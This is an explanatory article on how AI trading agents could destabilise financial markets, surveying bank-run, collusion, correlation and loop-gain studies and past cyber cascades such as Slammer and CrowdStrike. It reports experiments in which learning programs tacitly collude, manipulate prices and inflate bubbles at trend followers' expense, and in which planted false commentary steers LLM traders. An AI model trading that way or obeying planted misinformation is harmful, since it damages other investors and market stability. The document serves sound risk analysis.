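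The result therefore depends on how the program is trained. Anand and colleagues acknowledge that constant random trials would counteract the bias, but they consider them unrealistic because training is costly. That is a fair point about live trading, where a random trial can lose real money, but a careful firm could keep running trials in a simulator at almost no cost. Commercial trading systems are also far more elaborate than a table of scores. Still, the experiment identifies a fault that testing one program at a time could miss, since a single Q-learning investor in a fund without default risk behaved almost exactly as theory recommends.

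In *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a short summary for the ECB, the same researchers write that all Q-learning investors redeem even when the fund is strong, but this holds only for the version with default risk.

### Language models that disagree

The other AI investors in *Ex Machina* were 30 separate copies of DeepSeek's R1, an open LLM from 2025 that writes out its reasoning. Each received the rules and the fund's strength and made one decision, with no practice rounds. All 30 redeemed from weak funds and stayed in strong ones. Default risk made almost no difference, because the models compared average payoffs. They calculated the break-even points correctly, including the 20 redemptions at a strength of 0.6.

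In the middle range, the copies made different choices even though they had the same instructions and the researchers had set randomness to its minimum. At a strength of 0.55, some copies stayed because they assumed the others would settle on the outcome that was best for everyone. Others redeemed because they assumed the rest would play safe, treated every possibility as equally likely, or prepared for the worst case. The instructions gave no reason to prefer one assumption over another, so tiny numerical differences between runs were enough to change the copies' reasoning.

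This disagreement makes the outcome harder to predict, but it can also protect the fund. If 10 investors redeem at a strength of 0.6, those who stay receive about 1.13, more than they would have got by redeeming. A run needs nearly all investors to redeem, which did not happen with these models. Whether LLMs from different companies disagree as much is a separate question. Kazinnik told the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2025) that LLMs are the safer choice for financial stability, and that Q-learning produces more coordination, often "on the wrong thing".

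The LLMs' behavior matched theory again when they received private signals. Each copy was given only a noisy estimate of the fund's strength and told how the noise worked. Every copy then reasoned that the others would redeem below some cutoff, and the copies switched from redeeming to staying at around the predicted strength. At a strength of 0.55, 16 copies redeemed and 14 stayed because their signals differed.

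| What investors know | Q-learning investors | LLM investors |
|---|---|---|
| Exact strength, no default risk | All switch at 0.558 | Split between 0.5 and 0.77 |
| Exact strength, default risk | Redeem up to about 0.85 | Almost unchanged |
| Signal within 0.01, no default risk | Close to theory | Close to theory |
| Signal within 0.05, no default risk | Redeem more than theory predicts | Close to theory |

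The wording of the task also mattered. When the researchers removed all mention of funds and money but kept the payoffs the same, the LLMs less often chose the option equivalent to redeeming. Anand and colleagues suspect that training on human feedback had made the model more cautious about financial risk. If so, a change in training or in a firm's instructions could shift the point at which thousands of agents leave, even if the market's rules stayed the same.

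The experiment had no human participants. It compared the LLM's choices with those of the rational investors in economic theory, and real depositors may run earlier or later than theory predicts. The study therefore shows only that this LLM stayed close to theory in a game with a single decision, not that LLMs are less likely to run than human investors.

A longer game produced much less reassuring results. In *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*, Fu, Xu and Ren (2026) gave fifteen LLM depositors twelve rounds to stay or withdraw. The depositors could see the bank's condition in the previous round but could not communicate. The bank would have survived if they had stayed, yet it failed in 77% of the 35 games. The study tested seven models from six families, and for four of the models, the bank failed in every game. In a similar test with eight lenders whose loans came due at different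 times, 83% of games ended in default.

When depositors decide repeatedly rather than once, a feedback loop can develop. A few withdrawals force the bank to sell assets at a discount, which makes the next round's figures look worse, and more depositors leave. This probably explains much of the difference from the ECB experiment, though the two studies also used different models, payoffs and instructions.

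The method may explain part of the failure rate. Each depositor reported a probability of withdrawing, and the simulation then drew the action at random. A depositor who reports only 5% in every round has a 46% chance of withdrawing at least once in twelve rounds, so even agents that report low probabilities could start a run. Fu and colleagues also chose the bank's finances so that it could either survive or fail. The 77% rate is evidence that LLM agents can fall into a run without any instruction to cause trouble, but it is weak evidence of how often real banks would fail.

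The same agents did far better when they could make binding promises. In one version, depositors could form a coalition whose members had to give notice before withdrawing and could see how much money the others had committed. The failure rate fell from 77% to 26%. The promises worked best when many depositors joined early, before withdrawals had begun to trigger more withdrawals. A bank whose customers use AI agents might therefore gain more from giving those agents a way to commit than from making each agent smarter.

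### Algorithms that profit from instability

AI investors could cause trouble without panicking. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee has warned that trading bots might learn that volatility is profitable and act to increase it, according to Gizmodo's *Autonomous AI Could Wreak Havoc on Stock Market, Bank of England Warns*. Economists at the Wharton School in Philadelphia and a colleague in Hong Kong have produced this behaviour in experiments with simulated markets.

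In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) first studied collusion by simulating a market in which a few speculators know what an asset is worth. If the speculators compete, each trades heavily on that knowledge, the price soon reflects it, and little profit remains. A cartel would trade more cautiously and earn more. The simulated speculators were Q-learning programs that could not communicate and remembered very little past trading, but they still earned more than they could have under competition.

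When there was little random trading in the market, the programs learned to collude by punishing one another. They traded cautiously until the price strayed too far from its usual level, then all traded heavily for a while, which wiped out the gain from trading more aggressively than the others. When there was a lot of random trading, the programs gave up aggressive strategies for good after some unlucky losses, a version of the hot stove effect. Goldstein (2026), in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, calls the first case "artificial intelligence" and the second "artificial stupidity". At moderate levels of random trading, the collusion largely disappeared.

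Collusion of this kind makes the market less liquid and its prices less informative, though it is not itself a crash. A forced sale would then move prices further and raise the loop gain of any cascade it set off. The effect on forced sales is an inference, because the experiment did not include one.

Dou and colleagues call their study a qualitative proof of concept. They gave all the speculators the same algorithm with the same settings, which helped collusion emerge, though they say collusion does not strictly require this. They also argue that no speculator would want to adopt a better algorithm, because rivals would follow and everyone's profits would shrink. That argument is hard to reconcile with the behaviour of high-frequency traders, who have spent years and a lot of money trying to be slightly faster than one another.

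Their follow-up paper, *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (2026), is more worrying for financial stability. They added a planning module, which lets a program consider how its trades today will change the market tomorrow. They also added trend followers, who buy because prices have risen and sell because they have fallen. Arbitrageurs had limited ability to push prices back towards the asset's true value.

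The planning programs learned to create bubbles. After good news, they bought together and drove the price above the asset's value. Trend followers then joined in and drove it higher. The programs sold to the trend followers, and the price fell back. After bad news, the programs did the reverse. Programs without the planning module did not learn this strategy.

Coordinating on a bubble is harder than ordinary collusion. Once the bubble is large, each speculator wants to sell before the others. If one sells early, no large bubble forms, and the others have few ways to punish the seller. The programs got around both problems by tying their trades to price levels, again without communicating. They settled on the destabilising strategy only when trend following was strong, so the result depends on an existing feedback loop that the AI learns to exploit.

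People can use this strategy too. *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets* (2026) traces the idea to De Long, Shleifer, Summers and Waldmann, who showed that rational speculators may amplify the trades of trend followers, and derives a similar result for learning agents. Its experiments show that programs can discover the strategy and coordinate on it by themselves. *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (2026) shows that a single program can also learn to manipulate prices profitably from a fairly small set of trading data, without knowing the rules that govern prices. The program succeeded in a simulated market where prices were not too volatile and the effect of large trades on prices made such profits possible.

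Goldstein argues that behaviour in a laboratory is a better guide to behaviour outside it for algorithms than for people, because algorithms do not distinguish between the two settings. But even if the programs behave the same way in both, a real market differs from an experiment. It has many more competitors, who use different software and would try to profit from any bubble they recognised, and its trend followers may stop following trends once they have lost enough money. Goldstein also points out that researchers cannot yet look for these patterns in actual trading because they lack data on which traders use which algorithms.

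It is unclear how well people would cope. Brunnermeier (2026) warns in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* that AI agents can learn how people respond, while people may be unable to anticipate the agents. The trend followers in the Wharton experiment were in much the same position. But in slides for an ECB conference, Goldstein (2026) reports early theoretical work suggesting that human traders may keep an advantage in many cases, partly because they have information the algorithms lack.

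Regulators would also struggle to prove wrongdoing. They usually look for evidence that traders communicated or intended to mislead, and in the case of Navinder Singh Sarao they could point to orders he had placed intending to cancel them. If a group of programs had each learned to inflate prices, there would be no messages to find, and their owners might not know what the programs were doing.

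## What happens when many investors rely on the same few models?

The Wharton economists gave all their simulated speculators the same algorithm. Real investors choose their own software, but their decisions may still not be independent. Many AI tools for investors run on models from a few companies, and models from different companies may still make the same mistakes. If so, thousands of investors could buy or sell at the same time without coordinating.

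### How alike are different models?

Mistakes that traders share do not average out, no matter how many traders there are. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Jillian Ross and four colleagues at MIT and Harvard tried to measure how much LLM traders have in common.

Each trade can be split into two parts. Suppose a share is worth $120 and trades at $100. The part of an order that responds to the $20 gap is "corrective", because it pushes the price towards the true value. The rest, such as extra buying because the price has been rising, is "non-corrective". If the non-corrective parts of different traders' orders are correlated, the variance of their average (a measure of its spread) cannot fall below a single trader's variance multiplied by the correlation.

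The researchers gave seven LLMs 64 scenarios that varied in price gap, recent price trend, volatility and analyst opinion. The variance of a single model's non-corrective trading was 0.021. Averaging across more models could not reduce it below 0.010, which implies a correlation of about 0.48 between models. Averaging eight models would reduce the variance to 0.0026 if they were independent, but only to about 0.011 with this correlation.

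The more capable two models were, the more their non-corrective trades tended to agree. The capability scores came from general tests, not from trading. Capability and whether two models came from the same company together explained about half the variation in agreement among the 21 pairs. Ross and colleagues suggest that better models trained on overlapping data may learn to detect the same features, though they leave the cause open. An investor who sensibly switches to the best available model may therefore make the market less diverse.

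Whether two models came from the same provider made no significant difference to how correlated they were, and the researchers conclude that using more providers would not address the main cause of the correlation. The evidence for this is thin, because the seven models came from four providers and only three of the 21 pairs shared one. The pairs also overlap, since each model appears in several of them, so they contain much less information than 21 separate measurements would.

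The floor also doesn't measure only error, because non-corrective trading includes any response to price trends or analysts' opinions, and sensible traders might well agree about those. The researchers also averaged five answers from each model in each scenario, which removes some of the randomness that makes individual agents differ. Live agents that trade on a single answer would probably agree less. Anand and colleagues, for example, saw copies of one LLM split over whether to redeem.

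### A helpful herd, until the news is false

Correlated trading need not be harmful. Ross and colleagues also simulated a market for a single share over 100 rounds. The share's true value jumped from 100 to 120 after a third of the rounds and dropped to 90 after two thirds. Some traders were LLMs, which received a noisy estimate of the true value, and the rest traded at random.

The more LLMs took part, the closer the price stayed to the true value. When all the traders were LLMs, the average gap was between 1.3 and 2.1, depending on the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the three models in this experiment, had the largest gap because it placed the most cautious orders. Doing better than random traders is easy, since a one-line program that bought below the estimate and sold above it would also have moved the price toward the true value.

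The researchers then added eight pieces of market commentary to every round. When the comments were generic and conflicting, the LLMs still kept the price closer to the true value than random traders did. In another version, the researchers used all eight comments to tell the agents that the estimate of the share's value was 25 to 30% too high and that they should trade on a lower figure. If the share was really worth 120 and traded at 100, an agent that followed the comments would value it at 92 to 96 and sell.

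Many agents did so. When all the traders were LLMs, the average gap between price and true value was five to seven times as large as in a market of random traders. Claude Sonnet 4.6 traded in the right direction 42% of the time, compared with 100% under the mixed commentary.

This test was extreme, and the researchers ran each setting only three times. The false message was unanimous and repeated in every round, and no informed trader could profit by betting against the LLMs. The researchers tried no intermediate case, such as five false comments and three true ones, so the experiment does not show how much misinformation it takes to make the LLMs harmful rather than helpful. Each simulated market also contained only one LLM alongside the random traders, so the experiment could not show whether a mixture of models would have been less misled by the false message.

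### Millions of clients, two opinions

*Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) describes a larger simulation that does include several model providers. It represents a future in which AI agents manage the savings of many ordinary investors. Each client's agent forms a view of 20 large US companies, chooses how much of each company's stock to hold, checks the client's risk every day and trades immediately. The agents follow formulas and do not run on an LLM. Kohli, an independent researcher, set the agreement between providers at 0.48, the correlation that Ross and colleagues measured, so the weaknesses of that estimate also affect the simulation.

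To find out how independent the clients really are, Kohli used data on AI chatbots. In September 2026 one company had 80.5% of worldwide use, which gives two randomly chosen users a 66% chance of having the same provider. Kohli assumed that a client's personal circumstances account for 40% of the variation in the agents' opinions and the underlying model for 60%. The correlation between two clients' agents is then

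0.6 × (0.48 + 0.52 × 0.66) ≈ 0.49

For a very large number of clients, the effective number of independent decision-makers is 1 divided by this correlation, or about 2.0. The average opinion of a million clients would therefore vary as much as the average opinion of two independent people. Even if no two clients shared a provider, the effective number would rise only to about 3.5.

That result depends heavily on personal circumstances accounting for 40% of the variation. If they accounted for 80%, the same formula would give about six decision-makers. Chatbot use is also only a rough guide to the models behind investment platforms. Business spending on AI models is less concentrated, and using those figures, Kohli gets 2.7 decision-makers.

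### How large an AI share would be too large?

Kohli's agents also follow automatic selling rules. Half of them reduce their holdings when prices become more volatile, and 30% halve their holdings once a client has lost 15%. Both resemble portfolio insurance, the rule that many funds followed in 1987. To show when such rules become dangerous, Kohli derives a loop gain:

loop gain = AI share of the market × fraction of that money under the rule × sales per 1% price fall × price impact

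The fund in the earlier example sold $24 million of shares after a 10% fall, or 2.4% of its original value for every 1% that prices fell. Suppose AI agents manage a tenth of the market and apply the same rule to half of that money. A 1% fall then makes them sell 0.12% of the market. If selling 1% of the market lowers prices by 2.5%, these sales cause a further fall of 0.3%. The loop gain is 0.3, and the total fall ends up about 1.4 times as large as the first.

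The critical share is the AI share at which the loop gain reaches 1. In this invented case it is one third. At a share of 30% the loop gain is 0.9, which would multiply the first fall by ten.

Kohli's full simulation never came near a critical share. It assumes that price impact follows a square-root law, which is well supported by evidence from real trading. Under this law, selling four times as much lowers the price only about twice as far, so each further round of sales lowers the price less than the simple formula predicts. Kohli also tried a harsher version, in which price impact was proportional to sales and all agents followed the rules. Even then, the estimated loop gain reached only 0.06 at an AI share of 20%.

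The agents still made bad weeks worse. Kohli measures tail selling by how far the agents' own trades push down share prices over five days, using the fall that only one period in a hundred exceeds. This fall was 62 basis points when agents managed 1% of the market, 141 at 5% and 216 at 15%. That was 1.47 to 1.90 times the tail selling caused by conventional automated advisers, which had the same opinions but reviewed each client only once a month, on different days. These ratios come from three runs each and are imprecise. At a 5% share, the average ratio was 1.82, plus or minus 0.79.

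A regulator watching ordinary volatility would hardly notice the agents. Over ten simulated years, the share index's yearly volatility was 19.5% without them and 19.7% when they managed 15% of the market.

Kohli also replayed seven real market falls with AI agents added. The second column shows how far the 20 shares fell without them.

| Episode | Fall without AI agents | Extra fall at a 10% AI share, in basis points |
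|---|---|---|
| 1998 hedge fund crisis | 25.3% | 253 ± 61 |
| 2000–01 dot-com crash | 26.3% | 109 ± 75 |
| 2008 financial crisis | 67.8% | −148 ± 26 |
| 2011 euro crisis | 18.8% | 178 ± 37 |
| 2018 volatility shocks | 23.2% | 88 ± 149 |
| 2020 pandemic crash | 39.7% | 858 ± 112 |
| 2022 bear market | 17.8% | −15 ± 100 |

In 2020 the agents deepened the fall by 858 basis points, from 39.7% to about 48.3%. In 2008 they sold early and pushed prices down by as much as 604 basis points, but they bought again in calmer periods before the market reached its low, so they did not deepen the trough. Such agents do the most harm when prices fall too fast for them to change course.

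The figure for 2020 may be too high. Kohli treats actual prices as if they reflected only the companies' real prospects, but those prices also reflect forced selling by the funds of the time, some of which followed similar rules. If AI agents replaced those funds instead of joining them, the agents would add less. Kohli also leaves out traders who might see the forced selling coming and could soften the fall by buying cheap shares or worsen it by selling first.

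### Shared models and shared selling rules

In the simulation, tail selling was no worse when all clients used the same model than when they used many providers, and among agents with strong opinions it was somewhat lower.

Most of the agents' opinions are about which shares to prefer. An agent that prefers one company buys its shares and sells those of another, so a million agents with the same opinion cause crowding in a few companies but little net selling across the market. The selling rules, however, require the agents to reduce all their holdings at once when volatility rises, regardless of their opinions of individual companies.

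This finding depends partly on the kinds of opinion Kohli allowed for. If a popular model told its users to move their savings out of shares altogether, its opinion would cause the same market-wide selling that a rule would. Kohli tested something close to this by making the agents too pessimistic for five days, as might happen if an attacker tampered with their news sources.

When the error affected every provider, prices fell by about 122 basis points with today's market shares and 128 with ten providers of equal size. Diversity gave no protection because all the agents had received the same false signal. When the error affected only one provider, prices fell much more if the market was concentrated. A compromised provider with 80% of clients caused a fall of 105 basis points, compared with 19 for one of ten equal providers.

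A false story like the misleading commentary in the smaller experiment would also do harm in a diverse market if it reached every model. Using several providers protects against a fault inside one of them, such as a bad update or a successful attack.

Kohli's results also provide evidence about how much of the damage comes from feedback. Kohli built a fragility index that regulators could calculate from the agents' total trading, public share prices and an estimate of price impact. The index rises with the size of the agents' joint trades and with the loop gain. In 240 simulated economies, Kohli used the index from the first two and a half years to predict tail selling in the next two and a half. In the economies held back for testing, the index explained 56% of the variation in tail selling, compared with 23% for the AI share of the market and none for provider concentration.

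Without the loop gain, the index still explained 56%. Kohli expects the loop gain to matter only near the critical share, which these economies did not approach. In this simulation, then, AI made market falls larger mainly because many agents sold at the same time, and further rounds of selling added little. Earlier crashes suggest that this may not hold in real markets, where borrowed money can force investors to sell repeatedly.

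### What reduced the selling

If the simultaneous sales cause the damage, making agents sell at different times should help. Kohli tested several remedies with AI agents managing 5% of the market.

| Change | Effect on tail selling |
|---|---|
| Ten equal providers instead of today's shares | No measurable change |
| Large random differences added to the agents' opinions | 12% more |
| Trades spread over five days | 24% less |
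| Different settings for the clients' selling rules | 52% less |
| A daily cap on AI trading once the total passes a limit | 35% less |
| Spread trades, different settings and the cap together | 63% less |

The combination worked under all 14 sets of alternative assumptions Kohli tried, with reductions of 59 to 70%. It had no measurable cost for clients, and the cap applied on only 0.7% of days because the other two measures had already reduced the selling. In the replay of 2020, the extra fall shrank from 858 to 252 basis points, though the margin of error on the smaller figure is as large as the figure itself.

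Which remedy works better depends on the agents' selling rule. When all agents sold in response to volatility, varying their settings reduced tail selling by 65%, while slower trading reduced it by only 19%. All the agents see the same volatility, so varying their settings helps by making them respond at different points. When all agents sold in response to their clients' losses, slower trading worked better, reducing tail selling by 34%, because the clients already reached their loss limits at different times but each sale was large.

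These results apply to a market in which every platform adopts the measures. A single platform might do better by letting its clients sell immediately while other platforms' clients waited. The same incentive to get out first makes bank runs possible, and it suggests that a voluntary arrangement would break down easily. Regulators would probably have to require the measures, or at least check that platforms had not all chosen the same settings.

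### A rival formula

Another attempt to calculate the danger blames a different loop. Meng and Chen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, are concerned with AI systems that learn from prices which their own earlier predictions helped to move. The systems then look more accurate than they are, and investors rely on them more. In place of Kohli's loop gain, the paper has

coupling = AI adoption × correlation of AI signals × strength of this feedback / price impact

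As with loop gain, the total effect is the original shock divided by 1 minus the coupling. Meng and Chen put adoption among large investors at 70%, the correlation between AI signals at 0.60 and the feedback from predictions to prices at 0.28. They estimate a coupling of 0.15 to 0.35, which would make losses in a crash 18 to 54% larger. If AI signals were independent, or if predictions did not influence prices, there would be no extra loss.

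Price impact has opposite effects in the two formulas. AI selling is more dangerous in Kohli's formula when each sale moves the price further, but less dangerous in Meng and Chen's, where price impact is in the denominator. Kohli's version better fits the crashes of 1987 and 2010, when selling did the most damage after buyers had become scarce. Meng and Chen also call the quantity in their denominator "market depth" in one passage and the inverse of market depth in another, so it is hard to know what their formula implies for a real market.

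Meng and Chen's evidence comes from the share holdings that large US investment managers must report every quarter. Between 2013 and 2016, an average of 38% of managers' ten largest holdings overlapped. From late 2016 to 2022, after investment firms had begun to adopt modern machine learning, the overlap was 52%. The growth of index funds and of a few giant technology companies could have produced a similar change. Meng and Chen report tests meant to exclude such explanations, but they describe their causal evidence as "suggestive".

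Investors who hold similar shares don't necessarily sell them at the same time, and quarterly reports cannot show what happened within a single day or week. The estimate of 70% adoption is even weaker, because it is inferred from the same rise in similarity that AI is supposed to explain. The comparison also ends in 2022, so it doesn't cover LLM agents.

### What AI agents do in markets today

Much of the concern is about trading by AI agents, which hardly exists yet. In *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026), a June speech, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability said that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, but that this could change quickly. Kohli also acknowledges that trading by AI agents does "not yet exist at scale", which is why the simulation uses no data from actual agents.

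There are a few exceptions. Slides by the economist Alejandro Lopez-Lira, *Can large language models trade?*, mention a portfolio of 50 million run with GPT models. In any major currency, that is far too little to move a large market.

Surveys give much higher figures because they count any use of AI. Kohli cites a March 2026 survey of 938 US investors, in which 62% said they used AI tools for investment decisions. Only 22% used them to help with portfolio decisions. Meng and Chen cite a 2025 industry survey in which about 91% of hedge funds were using AI tools or planning to. That figure would include funds that use a chatbot to summarise company reports and funds that only plan to use AI.

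Another common statistic is that algorithms carry out 60 to 80% of share trading. Meng and Chen take it from studies published in 2011 and 2014, before LLMs existed. It covers all algorithmic trading, so it doesn't measure how much trading AI agents do.

Shared models could affect markets even before AI agents trade without human approval. If thousands of analysts ask the same model about the same news, their colleagues may place similar orders. The people who approve those orders slow trading down, but they do not make the model's advice more varied. None of the experiments above included human approvers.

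### How the Bank of England's view has changed

The Bank of England has followed the subject more publicly than most regulators. In May 2024 Jonathan Hall, an external member of its Financial Policy Committee, discussed the risks in a speech, *Monsters in the deep?* (Hall, 2024). According to Global Trading's piece of the same title, he warned that trading programs might collude or make markets more volatile if the people working with them don't fully understand them.

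In October 2025 Hall told a parliamentary committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at that time, as Les Commons reported in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. He said that herding was among the possible risks and that the Bank would keep watching. The committee later accused the Bank of taking a "wait and see" approach. Sarah Breeden, the deputy governor, rejected this in a letter of 1 April 2026, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*. By then the Bank was simulating AI risks with a focus on herding, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026).

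In the June speech, Breeden went further and said that agents responding in the same way to the same trigger could amplify volatility in a crisis. She also said that the existing rules "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents". Seers (2026), reporting for Reuters, called this a potential shift, because the Bank had insisted for years that its existing rules were sufficient.

By November the warnings were more frequent. Hall said that AI trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity, as Jakubowski (2026) reported in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*. Two weeks later, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) said recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control AI agents, individually and in groups. It also warned that common technologies and providers were linking financial firms more closely.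 Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) adds that the committee had examined what might happen when many agents respond to similar information.

The change is smaller than it appears, because Hall's 2025 statement was about the risk at that moment, while the 2026 warnings are mostly about what more capable agents could do. The November report found that the growth of AI was making cyber and operational risks a more prominent threat to financial stability. It linked some of the year's market swings to changing expectations about AI companies' profits, but did not attribute the swings to AI traders.

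Better evidence may come from an experiment by the Bank of England, Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) puts LLM agents in charge of portfolios in a simulated market. The researchers plan to compare the LLM agents with simpler rule-based agents, find out what makes the LLM agents act alike, and test ways of changing their behaviour. The project was still under way in June 2026.

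## How have cyber failures outrun the people responding to them?

Computers that run the same software can all fail at once, much as investors who rely on the same model may all sell at once. In some cases a worm copies itself from machine to machine, so every infected machine helps to spread it. In others, a trusted supplier sends a faulty change to all its customers. Good records exist for four such failures, none of them caused by AI: the Slammer worm of 2003, the NotPetya attack of 2017, the CrowdStrike update of 2024 and the Amazon outage of 2025.

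### The epidemic model

A simple model of infectious disease also describes how a worm spreads:

rate of new infections = contact rate × infected share × uninfected share

The contact rate is the number of vulnerable machines that one infected machine reaches per minute. At a contact rate of 5, the infected share grows by about 5 percentage points a minute when it is 1%, by 125 points a minute when it is 50%, and by about 5 again when it is 99%. The number of infections keeps doubling early on because nearly every contact reaches an uninfected machine. The early doubling time is about 0.69 divided by the contact rate, or a little over 8 seconds in this example. Growth slows towards the end because nearly every contact reaches a machine that already has the worm.

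The Slammer worm chose its targets at random, so how quickly it found new victims depended on how common vulnerable machines were. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that an infected machine at first tried about 4,000 addresses a second. Of the internet's roughly 4.3 billion possible addresses, at least 75,000 belonged to vulnerable machines. An infected machine would therefore find one about every 14 seconds, which gives a doubling time of about 10 seconds. The researchers measured 8.5 seconds, plus or minus one second.

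If only 20,000 machines had shared the flaw, the doubling time would have been about 37 seconds by the same calculation. When more machines run the same software, a worm therefore has more victims and reaches them sooner. Less common software is still at risk, because even at the slower pace the worm would spread from one machine to 20,000 in about nine minutes.

### Slammer, January 2003

The Slammer worm began to spread shortly before 05:30 UTC on Saturday 25 January 2003, through a flaw in Microsoft's database software. Microsoft had released a fix about six months earlier, but tens of thousands of machines still lacked it. The whole worm fitted into one short message, and an infected machine could send out copies without waiting for replies. Code Red, a worm from 2001, had to wait for an answer from each address it tried, and the number of machines it infected doubled only every 37 minutes.

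At one doubling every 8.5 seconds, the Slammer worm would have grown from one infected machine to 75,000 after about 16 doublings, or 2.3 minutes. It actually took up to ten minutes to infect 90% of the vulnerable machines. Attempts to infect machines that were already infected explain only a little of the difference, because the epidemic formula accounts for them and still reaches 90% after about 2.7 minutes.

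The worm's own traffic probably explains most of the rest. After about three minutes, infected machines were together trying 55 million addresses a second, and the total then rose more slowly because many networks were full. About 14,000 machines could have produced that much traffic at their early pace. Each additional infected machine mostly competed with the others for the same connections, which slowed Slammer's spread. The ten minutes are also an upper limit, since the researchers could not tell exactly when each machine was infected.

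People responded quickly by ordinary standards. Within an hour, many sites were blocking Slammer's traffic, which was easy to recognise and used a channel that few important services needed. If the worm had travelled as ordinary web traffic, blocking it could have done more harm than the worm itself. The blocking relieved the networks, but it came long after Slammer had infected almost every machine it could. Defenders would have had to stop the worm within ten doublings, or 85 seconds, to limit it to about a thousand machines. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003) concludes that defences against such worms have to work automatically.

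Slammer's traffic crashed network equipment and cut off many sites, even though the worm carried no instructions to destroy or steal data. It disrupted some of Bank of America's cash machines and the data-entry terminals of an emergency call centre near Seattle, and airlines cancelled flights. The earlier Code Red worm was more than 200 times slower but infected over 359,000 machines, nearly five times as many as researchers could confirm for Slammer.

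### NotPetya, June 2017

NotPetya did far more damage because it made data permanently unreadable. It looked like ransomware, which locks up files until the victim pays, but its makers had not designed it to keep the codes needed to unlock them. The British and US governments blamed the Russian military. Russia denied responsibility and pointed out that the program had infected Russian computers too (Fortune, 2018). US prosecutors later charged six Russian military intelligence officers over this and other attacks (U.S. Department of Justice, *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged*, 2020).

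NotPetya was aimed at Ukraine. *Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020) describes how the attackers hid it in accounting software that Ukrainian firms used to report their taxes. International companies with Ukrainian subsidiaries also used the software, and their internal networks connected those subsidiaries to offices around the world. NotPetya could also collect passwords from a machine that lacked the latest security fixes and use them to enter machines that had the fixes. It therefore combined both routes, arriving through a trusted supplier and then copying itself.

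Inside a company, the NotPetya malware spread too fast for staff to react. "By the second you saw it, your data center was already gone," a researcher at the network company Cisco told Wired, as quoted by InsideHook.

Crosignani and colleagues identified eight listed companies outside Ukraine and Russia that NotPetya hit directly. Together they reported losses of about $1.8 billion, including $670 million at the drug maker Merck, $400 million at the delivery company FedEx and $300 million at the shipping company Maersk. The advertising group WPP had more assets than FedEx but lost only about $15 million. Its systems were not fully integrated, which limited the damage. This supports the engineers' view that tight coupling is largely a choice, though WPP may have made that choice for reasons other than security.

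Customers of the companies hit by NotPetya lost more than the companies themselves. Crosignani and colleagues compared these customers' profits with those of similar firms whose suppliers were not hit, and estimated the customers' losses at $7.3 billion. Customers with few alternative suppliers suffered most. The estimate depends on how well the comparison firms match, because any other trouble that affected only the customers would be counted as damage from NotPetya.

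The losses did not spread much further. Crosignani and colleagues found no significant effect on the customers' own customers or on the suppliers of the companies that NotPetya hit. The affected customers maintained employment and investment by drawing on their cash and borrowing from banks. Liberty Street Economics' *Cyberattacks and Supply Chain Disruptions* (2021), a shorter account by the same researchers, adds that this worked because NotPetya had not hit the banks.

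The often-quoted total of $10 billion is a White House estimate, according to a list of losses from Wired on Zinio. Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018) cites the security firm ESET as saying that 80% of the damage was in Ukraine. These figures cannot all measure the same thing, because 80% of $10 billion would leave only $2 billion for the rest of the world, and the eight companies and their customers alone lost about $9 billion by the estimates above. The total is best treated as a rough order of magnitude.

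### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside Windows, where it can watch for attacks. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, the company sent its customers a small file describing new signs of attack to look for, and their computers began to crash. It withdrew the file 78 minutes later, at 05:27, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the file had reached about 8.5 million machines by then. These were less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many ran critical services.

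CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a counting error. The new file required the software to check a 21st piece of information, but the software supplied only 20. When it tried to read the missing one, it accessed memory it should not have, and Windows crashed. The mismatch had existed since February. Tests missed it because the test files and all earlier updates accepted any value in the 21st position, so the software never had to read it. The program that checked each file before release was also written as if the software supplied 21.

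As at Knight Capital, several small faults had combined. The size of the failure depended on how many machines were online when the file went out. There was no feedback loop, because a crashed machine did not pass the fault to others.

CrowdStrike already released new versions of its main program in stages, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. But it sent files like the faulty one to everyone at once, to protect customers quickly against new attacks. If 1% of the affected machines had received the file first, about 85,000 would have crashed, and staff could have stopped the release there. After the outage, CrowdStrike began releasing these files in stages too. Most customers now wait longer for protection against a new attack, and the wait will matter more if AI helps attackers find flaws faster.

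Withdrawing the file did not repair machines that had already crashed. CrowdStrike's software loads early when Windows starts, so a machine could crash again before it downloaded the correction. The instructions in Microsoft's *KB5042421* required someone to restart each machine by hand in a special mode and, in some cases, enter a recovery key for its encrypted disk. The outage prevented some organisations from accessing those keys, according to TechTarget's *BitLocker workaround may offer aid for CrowdStrike customers*.

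CrowdStrike introduced automated repair methods on 22 July. Its *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that more than 97% of Windows installations of the company's software were online by 24 July and about 99% by 29 July. These percentages include machines that never crashed, so the share of crashed machines still out of action on 24 July may have been well above 3%.

CrowdStrike's product does use AI to detect attacks, which may have added to the confusion. The company says the faulty file, which contained fixed patterns written by its engineers, was separate from those functions.

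### The Amazon outage of October 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing power and storage to other companies. On 20 October 2025, a failure at its data centres in Northern Virginia disrupted many of those companies and took the messaging service Signal down for hours, according to heise online's *AWS Outage* (2025). The failure began when two copies of the same program interfered with each other.

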